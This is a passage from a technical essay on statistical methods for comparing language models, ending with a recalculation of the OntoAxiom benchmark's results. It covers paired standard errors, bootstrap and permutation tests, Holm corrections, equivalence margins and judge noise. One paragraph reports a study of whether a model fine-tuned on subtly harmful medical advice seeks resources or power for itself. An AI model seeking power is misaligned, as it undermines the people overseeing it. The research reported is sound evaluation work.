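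Averaging and pairing also helped when Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

Failed runs can break the pairing without anyone noticing, because each model's average then covers only the prompts it completed. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight open models turned the same prompt into a structured list of its rules and conditions. Two MiniMax models had average Jaccard similarities between runs of 0.96 and 0.70, but they had completed different sets of prompts, three for one model and six for the other. Both scored 1 on the two prompts that both had completed.

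### More runs or more documents

For a paired comparison over N documents with K runs of each system, the standard error of the average difference is

√((D² + P²/K) / N)

D, the data part, is the standard deviation of the true difference between the systems across documents. P, the prediction part, is how much the measured difference varies between runs on the same document. Extra runs reduce only the error from P, while extra documents reduce the error from both.

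The table shows this calculation for 100 documents with D = 0.20 and P = 0.30. To be significant, a measured difference must exceed the 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

| Runs of each system | Standard error | 95% threshold | Threshold if only these 100 documents matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0 |

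Going from one run to five lowers the threshold by a third, but going from five to twenty lowers it by only another 0.006. No number of runs can bring it below 0.039. The gain of 0.04 in the opening example would not be significant even after twenty runs, but it would be with five runs on 200 documents, where the threshold is 0.033.

If the answer key already covers more documents, using them is always better than repeating runs. One run on 500 documents takes as many model calls as five runs on 100, and its threshold is 0.032 instead of 0.047. Repeats become worthwhile when someone has to annotate each new document by hand. If annotating a document costs c and running both systems on it once costs r, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from about

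K = (P/D) × √(c/r)

runs. With the values above, that is 15 runs if annotation costs 100 times as much as a pair of runs, and three if it costs four times as much.

A small pilot can estimate D and P:

1. Run both systems at least twice on each pilot document and score every output.
2. For each document, calculate the variance of each system's scores across runs (dividing by K − 1) and add the two variances. Their average over the documents is P².
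3. For each document, subtract one system's average score from the other's. The variance of these differences across documents, minus P²/K, is D².

The last step subtracts P²/K because an average over a few runs still contains some prediction noise. In Wang's test on mathematics problems with five answers each, omitting this correction made the estimate of data noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Estimating prediction noise from the overall scores of a few runs is also unreliable. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on individual questions.

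N and K should be chosen before the main test, because someone who keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the difference crosses the threshold will report false gains more than 5% of the time.

#### What a test can reliably detect

If the true difference equals the significance threshold, a test will detect it only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore reports the difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.067 in the example with five runs.

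Even a careful test can miss a difference of several percentage points. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested small open models on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The study compared methods such as self-criticism against sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, with equal compute. The standard error of a paired difference was typically 2.6 percentage points, and Mirzaei concludes that the design can identify differences of about five to six points or more. A true difference would have to be about seven points for the design to detect it 80% of the time. The earlier study Mirzaei was checking used 100 questions per dataset and reported no error bars.

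### Resampling documents to compare F1

The formula for the standard error applies to scores that give each document one number and then average those numbers. F1 can work this way, but many papers pool the items from all documents first:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missing)

The two versions can rank the systems differently. In this made-up example, each system returns as many items as the key contains, so F1 equals the share of items that are right.

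| | Report with 100 items | Letter with 4 items | Average of the two F1s | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 right | 1 right | 0.525 | 0.779 |
| System B | 75 right | 4 right | 0.875 | 0.760 |

Pooling the items favours system A because the long report supplies nearly all of them, whereas averaging the document scores gives the letter equal weight. The tester should choose between the two methods before seeing the results, based on whether every item or every document matters equally.

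Pooled F1 is a ratio of totals, so the usual formula for the standard error of an average does not apply. The items are also not independent, because a model that misreads a table heading may get every value in the table wrong. Suppose that 100 documents contain 20 items each, and that correctness has a correlation of 0.2 between items in the same document. By the formula used earlier to convert nine judges into about two votes, the 2,000 items are equivalent to 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 417, independent items. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the standard error less than half its proper size.

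#### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap handles both problems by resampling whole documents:

1. For every document, save the number of correct, wrong and missing items from each system and each run.
2. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate both systems' F1 on this same draw and subtract. With several runs, calculate F1 for each run and average the results first.
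4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If the task is to propose axioms for whole ontologies, the unit to resample is the ontology. A benchmark such as OntoAxiom therefore has few independent units, however many axioms it contains. If a pipeline merges names across documents, an early error can spread to later documents, so the unit should be the group of documents it processed together. Kaplan applied the same principle to 30 test questions with six paraphrases each, bootstrapping whole questions rather than the 180 individual paraphrases.

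When documents are drawn at random, each should keep all its runs. The spread between documents already includes the prediction noise that remains after K runs, so also drawing runs at random would count some of that noise twice. For the same reason, Mirzaei may be too cautious in warning that the study's intervals leave out run-to-run variation because each method ran only once. In Wang's decomposition, the spread between questions includes both kinds of noise even with one answer per question, provided the model answers each question independently.

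#### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. If the two systems are equally good, it should not matter which output carries which system's name. For each document, the program swaps the two systems' outputs with probability 1/2. It then recalculates the difference in F1. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference, in either direction, was at least as large as the observed one.

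For scores that are either right or wrong, a sign test needs no simulation, and Wang shows that it agrees closely with the bootstrap and the variance formula. Wang also shows that only the documents on which the systems differ matter. If system A alone is right on W_A documents and system B alone is right on W_B, the difference between the systems, measured in standard errors, is (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B). With 60 wins against 40, this is 2, just enough for significance.

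With very few units, a permutation test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level. Five documents allow only 32 patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The choice of unit also matters. In Mirzaei's results, three methods in which a model repeatedly revises its work did worse than repeated sampling in all 16 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 65,000. But they came from six combinations of model and question set, and comparisons within a combination shared questions and a baseline. Counting the six combinations instead gives a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or 0.0156, which Mirzaei treats as the appropriate figure.

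#### When there are few documents

Small test sets also make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Most intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Wang considers relying on it safe above about 100 questions, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it below a few hundred.

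The bootstrap does not solve this problem. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many small evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases with fewer than 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong scores, none of the bootstrap methods reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. One smoothed variant performed well on continuous scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sample grew.

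The paper comes with free software, evalstats, which chooses a better-tested method according to the type of score and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo's tests covered averages but not pooled F1. Someone with a dozen ontologies can calculate F1 for each one, average the scores, and print all twelve differences so readers can check whether they have the same sign.

### Many comparisons at once

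If two systems are equally good, a test at the 5% level still finds a difference 5% of the time. Comparing eight systems in pairs takes 28 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 76%.

The Holm correction limits this risk. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. For three tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, the corrected values are 0.012, 0.040 and 0.040. The last is raised from 0.030 because a corrected value can't be lower than the one before it. All three remain significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by three, which would leave only the smallest significant.

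Mirzaei made 36 comparisons, and the number of significant results depended heavily on the correction:

| Correction | Significant results |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Holm, within each combination of model and question set | 10 |
| Holm, across all 36 comparisons | 2 |

One of the 15 uncorrected results seemed to show that a single answer at temperature zero beat repeated sampling by 5.7 points at equal cost. The difference was not significant after either correction.

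Deciding which tests to correct together is partly a matter of judgement. On the 18 prompts that both models completed, Sarkar found an average Jaccard of 0.77 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.39 for the larger GPT-OSS 120B, with a p-value of 0.0046. Correction raises this to 0.014 if it is the smallest p-value among three planned comparisons between models from the same company, or to 0.13 if it is the smallest among all 28 possible pairs. The tester therefore needs to list the comparisons before looking at the scores.

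The Holm correction remains valid when tests share documents, but it is then more cautious than necessary. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for such cases if there are at least 30 items. It resamples all the systems together, so it accounts for how strongly their scores are correlated.

### Showing that two systems perform the same

A result of "no significant difference" does not show that a cheaper model extracts as well as an expensive one, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. In the earlier example, a test with one run on 100 documents would usually miss a true loss of 0.05.

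An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two systems perform the same. The user first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The systems count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss beyond the margin and one to rule out a gain beyond it.

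Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), used this method to check whether ways of running a model faster made its answers worse. It set the margin at 0.3 points on a rating scale, which was the smallest difference that pilot tests could detect and smaller than any effect the judge had described as noticeable.

The equivalence margin has to be set before the results are known, because a margin chosen afterwards can fit almost any result. When Mirzaei's 7-billion-parameter model picked the best of its own eight answers, it scored 2.0 points lower on one question set than a majority vote over the same answers. The 95% interval ran from −5.3 to +0.7, so the difference was not significant. The 90% interval would be roughly −4.5 to +0.5, so the two methods count as equivalent with a margin of five points but not with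 a margin of three.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than showing a difference. With D = 0.20, P = 0.30 and five runs, a user needs about 550 documents for an 80% chance of showing that two identical systems differ by less than 0.03. A margin is also useful with large samples, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough. For example, a real gain of 0.005 may not justify a more expensive model.

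A finding of equivalence also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan's paper on drift tested whether a model trained on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, would seek more resources or power for itself. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the acceptable answer about as often as a version trained only on good advice, with a difference of 1.2 points and an interval from −3.2 to +1.4. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often.

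#### Comparing a model with itself

A null test runs the whole analysis on two sets of outputs from the same system, where the true difference is zero. About one 95% interval in twenty should exclude zero. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions and settings of two models. For the questions about self-interest, two of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected. Two samples of the same model typically differed by about three points. A study without a null test could easily have mistaken that gap for a real change.

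Someone comparing extraction prompts can run the old prompt twice as many times as planned, split its runs into two groups and compare them. If P is 0.30 and both prompts are equally variable, two single runs of the same prompt on 100 documents will differ by more than 0.059 about 5% of the time. Much larger gaps suggest a hidden change between the runs. Gaps of exactly zero suggest that a cache is returning stored responses.

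A null test, which compares a system with itself, cannot check whether the analysis handles data noise correctly. The true difference is zero on every document, so the choice of documents adds no noise. Error bars based only on reruns would pass the test, even though they are too narrow for comparing two different systems.

Testing the analysis on a known effect is also useful. Kaplan's earlier paper included two shortcuts that had already lowered quality in another experiment. The analysis detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but their sizes differed from the predictions by about a factor of two. The paper attributes this to different settings and an added type of question. For an extraction, a tester could delete 5% of the correct items from one set of saved outputs and check that the analysis detects the loss.

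### One ranking under resampling

Readers can't make such checks on many published comparisons. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Unusually, Sarkar audited the study's ranking after producing it.

Sarkar ranked the eight models by the average Jaccard similarity between their repeated outputs, then repeated the ranking 10,000 times, each time drawing the test prompts at random with replacement and scoring every model on the same draw. The last column shows how often each model kept its original rank.

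| Model | Prompts completed | Average Jaccard | Kept its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The ranking reliably identifies the least consistent model but not the most consistent one, and the order in the middle is mostly due to chance. Keeping the exact place is a strict standard, since a model fails it by moving one position. These percentages are not probabilities that a rank is correct. The leading model's result is based on only three prompts, so resampling cannot show how it would do on very different prompts.

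Besides resampling, the choice of which round of testing to keep changed the results. Some models had run on the same prompt in more than one round, and Sarkar could reasonably have kept either the round with the larger budget or the earliest one. Switching between these rules changed the figures for four of the eight models and the rank of three. It also changed the share of cases with perfect agreement from 28% to 20%.

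A mistake in the code mattered even more. The program used a fixed tolerance of 0.05 items to judge when an average had settled, although its documentation described the tolerance as relative to the average. Changing the tolerance to 5% of the average raised the number of cases that settled early from 50 to 80 out of 98.

Sarkar audited seven claims and assumptions. Only one, that GPT-OSS 120B was the least consistent model, remained strongly supported. Sarkar could repeat most of the analyses from saved outputs, but repeating the study itself was impossible because the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models within ten weeks.

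### Noise from prompts and judges

The calculations so far treat the prompt and the scoring method as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that treating them as fixed can leave out much of the uncertainty. Sarkar and Kaplan both cite this paper for the finding that standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard error is 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one, and a reported interval of ±5 points should be about ±8 to ±12.5.

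The range comes from Messing's own demonstrations, not from a survey of published evaluations, although Kaplan describes it as applying to typical ones. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the shortfall is 43% for a test of whether responses were safe and 57% for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The MMLU figure includes variation between the models tested, which is irrelevant when comparing two particular models.

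No single correction factor therefore carries over to extraction. In the safety test, three model judges labelled 141 responses under five wordings of the instructions. Disagreement between the judges over particular responses caused 44% of the variance, and the wording only about 4%. An extraction scored by exact matching has no judge, so it would lack the largest source of noise in that test.

Where prompts or judges do add noise, more documents cannot remove it. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000, they contained the average result over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a figure specific to that judge and wording.

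The earlier formula can include this noise. If the true difference between two systems varies between prompt wordings with a standard deviation of W, and the tester uses V wordings, the standard error becomes

√((D² + P²/K)/N + W²/V)

Suppose W is 0.02 in the example with 100 documents and five runs. Using one wording for all five runs raises the threshold from 0.047 to 0.061. Using a different wording for each run raises it only to 0.050, with the same number of model calls. Spreading the runs over several wordings therefore makes sense when comparing two models in general. If the user has already settled on one prompt, that prompt is part of the system and the W term does not apply.

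Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's error bars reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software that connects each model to them, the error bars no longer separated any of the pairs.

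Averaging over several judges does not remove a bias that they share. Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false findings, even when the judge agreed closely with people. For several measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often take as proof that a judge is trustworthy. If a judge slightly favours one system's style, a larger sample makes the false difference look more certain.

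Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the software uses that sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct the scores for the full set. In the simulations, this kept false findings near the intended 5% when the labelled sample was random. A sample of convenient or easy cases would not give the same protection.

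## A benchmark's robustness test, recalculated

OntoAxiom, the benchmark by Bakker and colleagues, is a good study for trying these calculations because they ran the whole experiment three times and published each run's average score. The averages were nearly the same, and Bakker and colleagues conclude that "the differences are small and the general observations still hold". The published figures support this for the largest differences in the study, but not for some of the smaller ones.

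### The experiment

The benchmark uses nine published ontologies, on subjects such as railways and pizza, with 15 to 93 classes each. It covers the five types of axiom introduced earlier. The paper reports 2,771 axioms in total, but its counts by type add up to 2,951. The difference, 180, equals the number of subproperty axioms.

Seven of the twelve models come from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, smaller versions of each, and o4-mini. The other five are open models. Bakker and colleagues prompted the models in two ways. The Direct approach asks for all five types of axiom at once, while Axiom-by-Axiom sends a separate prompt for each type. They ran each approach with no examples, one example and five examples. Twelve models, nine ontologies, five axiom types, two approaches and three example settings give 3,240 results per run.

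| Grouping | Highest F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom type | Subclass, 0.359 | Range, 0.030 |
| Ontology | FOAF (people and their contacts), 0.221 | ERA (railways), 0.055 |
| Model | o1, 0.197 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.065 |
| Approach and examples | Axiom-by-Axiom with one example, 0.130 | Direct with one example or none, 0.122 |
| Run | Third, 0.130 | First and second, 0.125 |

#### Two ways of averaging F1

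The F1 values in this table are harmonic means of average precision and average recall. For o1, precision is 0.249 and recall is 0.163, which gives 0.197. The paper's text gives scores of 0.164 for o1 and 0.197 for o4-mini, but its table of models gives 0.197 for o1 and 0.190 for o4-mini. The scores in the table of models are the ones to use because they match the precision and recall listed beside them.

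A separate comparison of model categories, such as open and proprietary, has F1 values about 16% lower than the table of models implies, probably because it averages the F1 of each result rather than computing F1 from average precision and recall. Suppose one result has precision 0.4 and recall 0.1, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.16, but average precision and average recall are both 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.25. The o1 score of 0.164 is also about 17% below 0.197, so it may come from the same calculation.

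### The case for the authors' conclusion

F1 differed by at most 0.005 between runs. It differed by up to 0.329 between axiom types, 0.166 between ontologies and 0.132 between models. If run-to-run variation were the main cause of these larger differences, the overall average would probably have changed more between runs.

The test was also thorough in that it repeated all 3,240 results. The scores for models, ontologies and axiom types appear to pool all three runs, which removes some of the noise, because their average precision (0.141) and recall (0.115) match the averages over the runs. The conclusion is also modest, since it covers the study's general observations without implying that every ranking would stay the same in a repeat.

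### From three runs to a standard error

The scores 0.125, 0.125 and 0.130 have a standard deviation of 0.0029. That is the noise in an average over all the results, and an average over fewer results is noisier. Suppose that every result varies independently between runs, and that two groups each contain a share f of the results. Over three runs, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about

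0.0029 × √(2 / (3f))

For the two approaches, f is 1/2 and the standard error is 0.0033. For two models, f is 1/12 and it is 0.0082.

| Comparison | Difference in F1 | Standard error from run noise | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass and disjointness axioms | 0.264 | 0.005 | 50 |
| FOAF and ERA | 0.166 | 0.007 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.045 | 0.008 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning or coding models and general models | 0.009 | 0.003 | 2.7 |
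| o1 and GPT-4.1 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 2.6 |
| Axiom-by-Axiom and Direct | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| o1 and o4-mini | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.9 |

The advantage of subclass axioms over disjointness axioms is far too large to be run-to-run variation. The paper's abstract presents Axiom-by-Axiom prompting's higher F1 as a finding, but the difference is no larger than its standard error. The same is true of o1's lead over o4-mini.

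#### How rough this is

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.0015 to 0.018. The threshold for significance also rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.3, so only the first three rows of the table pass it. Even if the true standard deviation were 0.018, the difference between subclass and disjointness axioms would still be eight standard errors.

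The assumption that results vary independently is also doubtful. If it were true, a single result would typically vary by about 0.16 between runs (0.0029 × √3,240), which is more than the average score. That is hard to believe because two fifths of the results concern domain and range axioms, whose average F1 is below 0.04. The rise in the third run therefore probably affected many results together.

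If every score rose equally, perhaps because something changed in the set-up, the rise cancels out when two models or prompts are compared, and the standard errors above are too large. But the rise could also have come from one model whose outputs failed to parse in the earlier runs. That model's score would have had to rise by 0.06, which is twelve times the overall change and more than the gap between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. The published averages are consistent with either explanation.

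The temperature setting raises another doubt about the comparison of o1 with o4-mini. The paper reports a temperature of 0.2 for all models, but Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models* lists temperature as unsupported for o1, o1-mini and o4-mini, in the versions the study used. If Bakker and colleagues accessed these models through a service with the same restriction, the setting had no effect, and these models' outputs may have varied more than the others'.

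### The two prompting approaches differ after all

F1 hides a real difference between the approaches. These figures average over the three example settings:

| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.158 | 0.101 | 0.123 |
| Axiom-by-Axiom | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.127 |

Repeating the calculation for precision and recall gives standard errors of 0.004 and 0.003. Both differences exceed eight standard errors and pass even the stricter threshold. Asking for one type of axiom at a time finds more of the axioms in the key, but a larger share of the output is wrong. An engineer who has to read every suggestion may prefer Direct, while one who wants a fuller list of candidates may prefer Axiom-by-Axiom. The gap in F1 is so small that the choice of F1 formula could decide which approach appears better overall.

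The average also doesn't show that the better approach varied by axiom type. Axiom-by-Axiom did better on subclass, domain and range axioms, Direct did better on disjointness, and the two were almost equal on subproperties.

The number of examples made no detectable difference to F1. The six combinations of approach and number of examples have F1 scores between 0.122 and 0.130, and the difference between any two has a standard error of about 0.006.

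### Claims about kinds of model

A claim that reasoning models do better than general ones is about kinds of model, so the sample is the set of models tested. In the study's category comparison, the five reasoning or coding models have an average F1 of 0.110, and the seven general models have 0.101. The first group includes both the best model in the study, o1, and one of the worst, Qwen2.5-Coder. The difference calculated from the individual models' scores is 0.011, with a standard error of 0.030, so another selection of five and seven models could easily reverse it. Bakker and colleagues describe the difference as small, though they also suggest that the task benefits from reasoning.

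The evidence that model size matters is stronger. Large models averaged 0.141 and small ones 0.093. These figures count Qwen3 as large, as the published averages imply. With eight large models and four small ones, the difference is 2.1 standard errors, just short of significance. The paper's statement that larger models "consistently outperform" smaller ones is too strong, because GPT-4.1-mini, with an estimated 8 billion parameters, scored 0.131 and beat four of the eight large models, including Llama 3.3 with 70.6 billion. The sizes of all seven OpenAI models are estimates, because the company does not publish them.

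Comparisons within a model family are cleaner. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o1 each scored 0.045 to 0.091 higher than their smaller versions, a gap of at least five standard errors of run-to-run noise. This is good evidence that the larger model does better in these three pairs, but three pairs are only weak evidence for a general rule.

Proprietary models beat open ones by 0.054, which is 2.7 standard errors and significant even when the models are treated as the sample. But every proprietary model in the study came from OpenAI, so the result can't be extended to proprietary models in general.

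### Nine ontologies

Claims about domains rest on a sample of nine ontologies. Their F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.054, so the average over the nine has a standard error of 0.018. Run-to-run noise in that average is only 0.0017. If the nine were a random sample of similar ontologies, the 95% interval for the average score on such ontologies would be about 0.08 to 0.17.

FOAF is clearly easier than ERA for these models, but the reason is uncertain. Bakker and colleagues suggest that FOAF covers a more general subject and was probably in the models' training data. The scores for the other ontologies only partly fit this explanation. Pizza, a well-known teaching example, scored 0.172, but gUFO, which defines abstract philosophical categories such as Endurant, scored almost the same (0.170), and the widely applicable time ontology scored 0.101. Size may also matter, since FOAF has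 60 properties and ERA has 459.

Some of the scores also rest on very few axioms. The averages appear to give each result equal weight, so the single range axiom in the Nord Stream ontology counts as much as all 456 in ERA. Of the 45 pairings of an ontology with an axiom type, 11 have four or fewer axioms in the key, and two of those have none. When the key has one axiom, recall is either 0 or 1, depending on a single line of output.

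Subclass axioms kept their lead even on the harder music ontology. Their F1 was 0.642 for FOAF and 0.218 for music, which is still twice the average for any other axiom type.

### Domain and range scores close to chance

The scores for domain axioms are so low that they should be compared with random guessing. If every domain in the key is a single class from the list, a program that picked one class from that list at random for each property would average a precision of about 0.024 and a recall of about 0.030 over the nine ontologies. The twelve models averaged a precision of 0.034 and a recall of 0.043.

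It would be surprising if models that find a third of the subclass axioms barely beat random choice on domains. Li and colleagues gave newer models a different task, building ontologies from questions. They scored the domain and range statements whose names matched the answer key, and the average F1 was 36.4%.

A mismatch between the output format and the answer key could be part of the explanation. The example in the Direct prompt puts the class first for a domain, as in [Event, happenedAt], but the property first for a range, as in [happenedAt, Place]. The Direct prompt without examples states no order, and the paper mentions accepting either order only for disjointness. Order alone is unlikely to explain everything, because adding examples would then have raised the scores more, and range scores are low too. Ranges are also difficult because many are not classes. In FOAF, the range of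 "name" is a literal (a plain value such as text), which a list of classes may not include.

None of this proves a scoring error, but repeating the runs could not have revealed one, since the same program would have scored every run the same way.

### What the three runs did not examine

Two runs with the same F1 can contain different axioms, and they can differ most when the score is low. The music ontology has 59 subclass axioms. A run that returned 59 axioms, 13 of them correct, would have an F1 of 0.22, about the average for that ontology. A second run could get the same score with those 13 correct axioms or with 13 other correct ones.

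The six prompt designs differ in how much they ask for and how many examples they give. None of the reported conditions changes only the prompt's wording or only the order of the classes.

**Invented names.** The scores count a name from outside the prompt as an ordinary error. Checking both ends of each axiom against the prompt's list of names could count these cases separately. Mishra, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse*, filtered generated triples against a known vocabulary but kept any triple with at least one end in it. Under that rule, the fabricated axiom from the earlier example, which places Author under Person, would pass because Person is on the list.

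If the answer key is missing correct axioms, they are again most likely to be disjointness axioms. GoodRelations, an ontology for online sales, has 37 classes and 256 disjointness axioms, while the music ontology has 60 classes and only two disjointness axioms. Such gaps may lower precision on disjointness, but subclass axioms also had about four times the recall (0.326, compared with 0.082 for disjointness).

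### Later results

All twelve models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Later results on OntoAxiom are hard to find, but *Open Ontologies* (2026), which tested a system that combines Claude with ontology software, includes some in its public repository. The paper's reference list gives different authors and a different title for the benchmark, so anyone comparing scores should first confirm that the data and matching rules are the same.

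Mishra and colleagues repeat the finding that models are better at subclass axioms than at other types, but they cite it from earlier research rather than measuring it again. The results from their own system, built on Qwen2.5-14B, are consistent with that finding. When the system had to extend a partial ontology, it reached an F1 of 0.854 on hierarchical relations and extracted no relations of other kinds. They attribute the absence of other relations partly to a set of permitted relations that favoured hierarchies.

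The study by Li and colleagues supports two of the broader observations, using nine newer models and six other ontologies. When models listed the classes and properties that each question required, average F1 ranged from 48.0% to 90.5% across ontologies but only from 59.1% to 66.5% across models. When the models built whole ontologies, the average structural scores of three prompting strategies were within three points of each other. As with OntoAxiom, the strategies behaved differently despite their similar averages. Feeding the questions in one at a time produced the most subclass relations, while repairing errors with software tools recovered more of the required axioms. The study ran each setting once, so it gives no estimate of run-to-run noise.

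*When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) provides a more controlled test of model size. It compares 13 models on four scientific ontologies, using the same prompts and the same retrieved passages. For assigning terms to classes in MatWerk, a materials science ontology, F1 rose from 25.0% with the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 58.1% with the 27-billion one, then fell to 39.4% with a 122-billion model that uses only 10 billion parameters at a time. But for finding subclass relations in the same ontology, the 122-billion model did better than the 27-billion one, with 23.1% against 12.1%.

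These results need the same scrutiny as OntoAxiom's. Babaei Giglou and colleagues report one score per setting, and the MatWerk test has only 29 terms. On that test, Qwen3.6-27B scored 36.6%, down from its predecessor's 58.1%, which they call a regression. The precision and recall figures imply that the newer model found 26 correct answers among 113 proposals and the older one 25 among 57, so the score fell because the newer model proposed about twice as many answers.

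### Outputs that would settle the open points

Bakker and colleagues provide full results and additional data in a public repository, so some of these checks may need only a new analysis:

1. **Each model's score in each run.** These 36 numbers would show whether the third run's rise came from one model or from all of them, and would replace the assumption of independence with a measurement.
2. **Scores for each ontology under each condition.** They would allow the paired comparisons that Wang recommends, with ontologies as the sample. Eight of the nine have disjointness axioms. If subclass axioms scored higher in all eight, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.008.
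3. **The raw outputs of all three runs.** A program could compute the Jaccard similarity between runs and count names that the prompt did not contain.
4. **About 50 domain and range answers beside the key.** Reading them should be enough to reveal a consistent mismatch in order or naming.
5. **A blind review of apparent errors.** A random sample for each axiom type, with extra disjointness axioms, would show how many are correct but missing from the key.
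6. **A small new experiment.** Two or three models, including a current one, could run several times on reworded prompts and reordered class lists, with identical repeats as the baseline.
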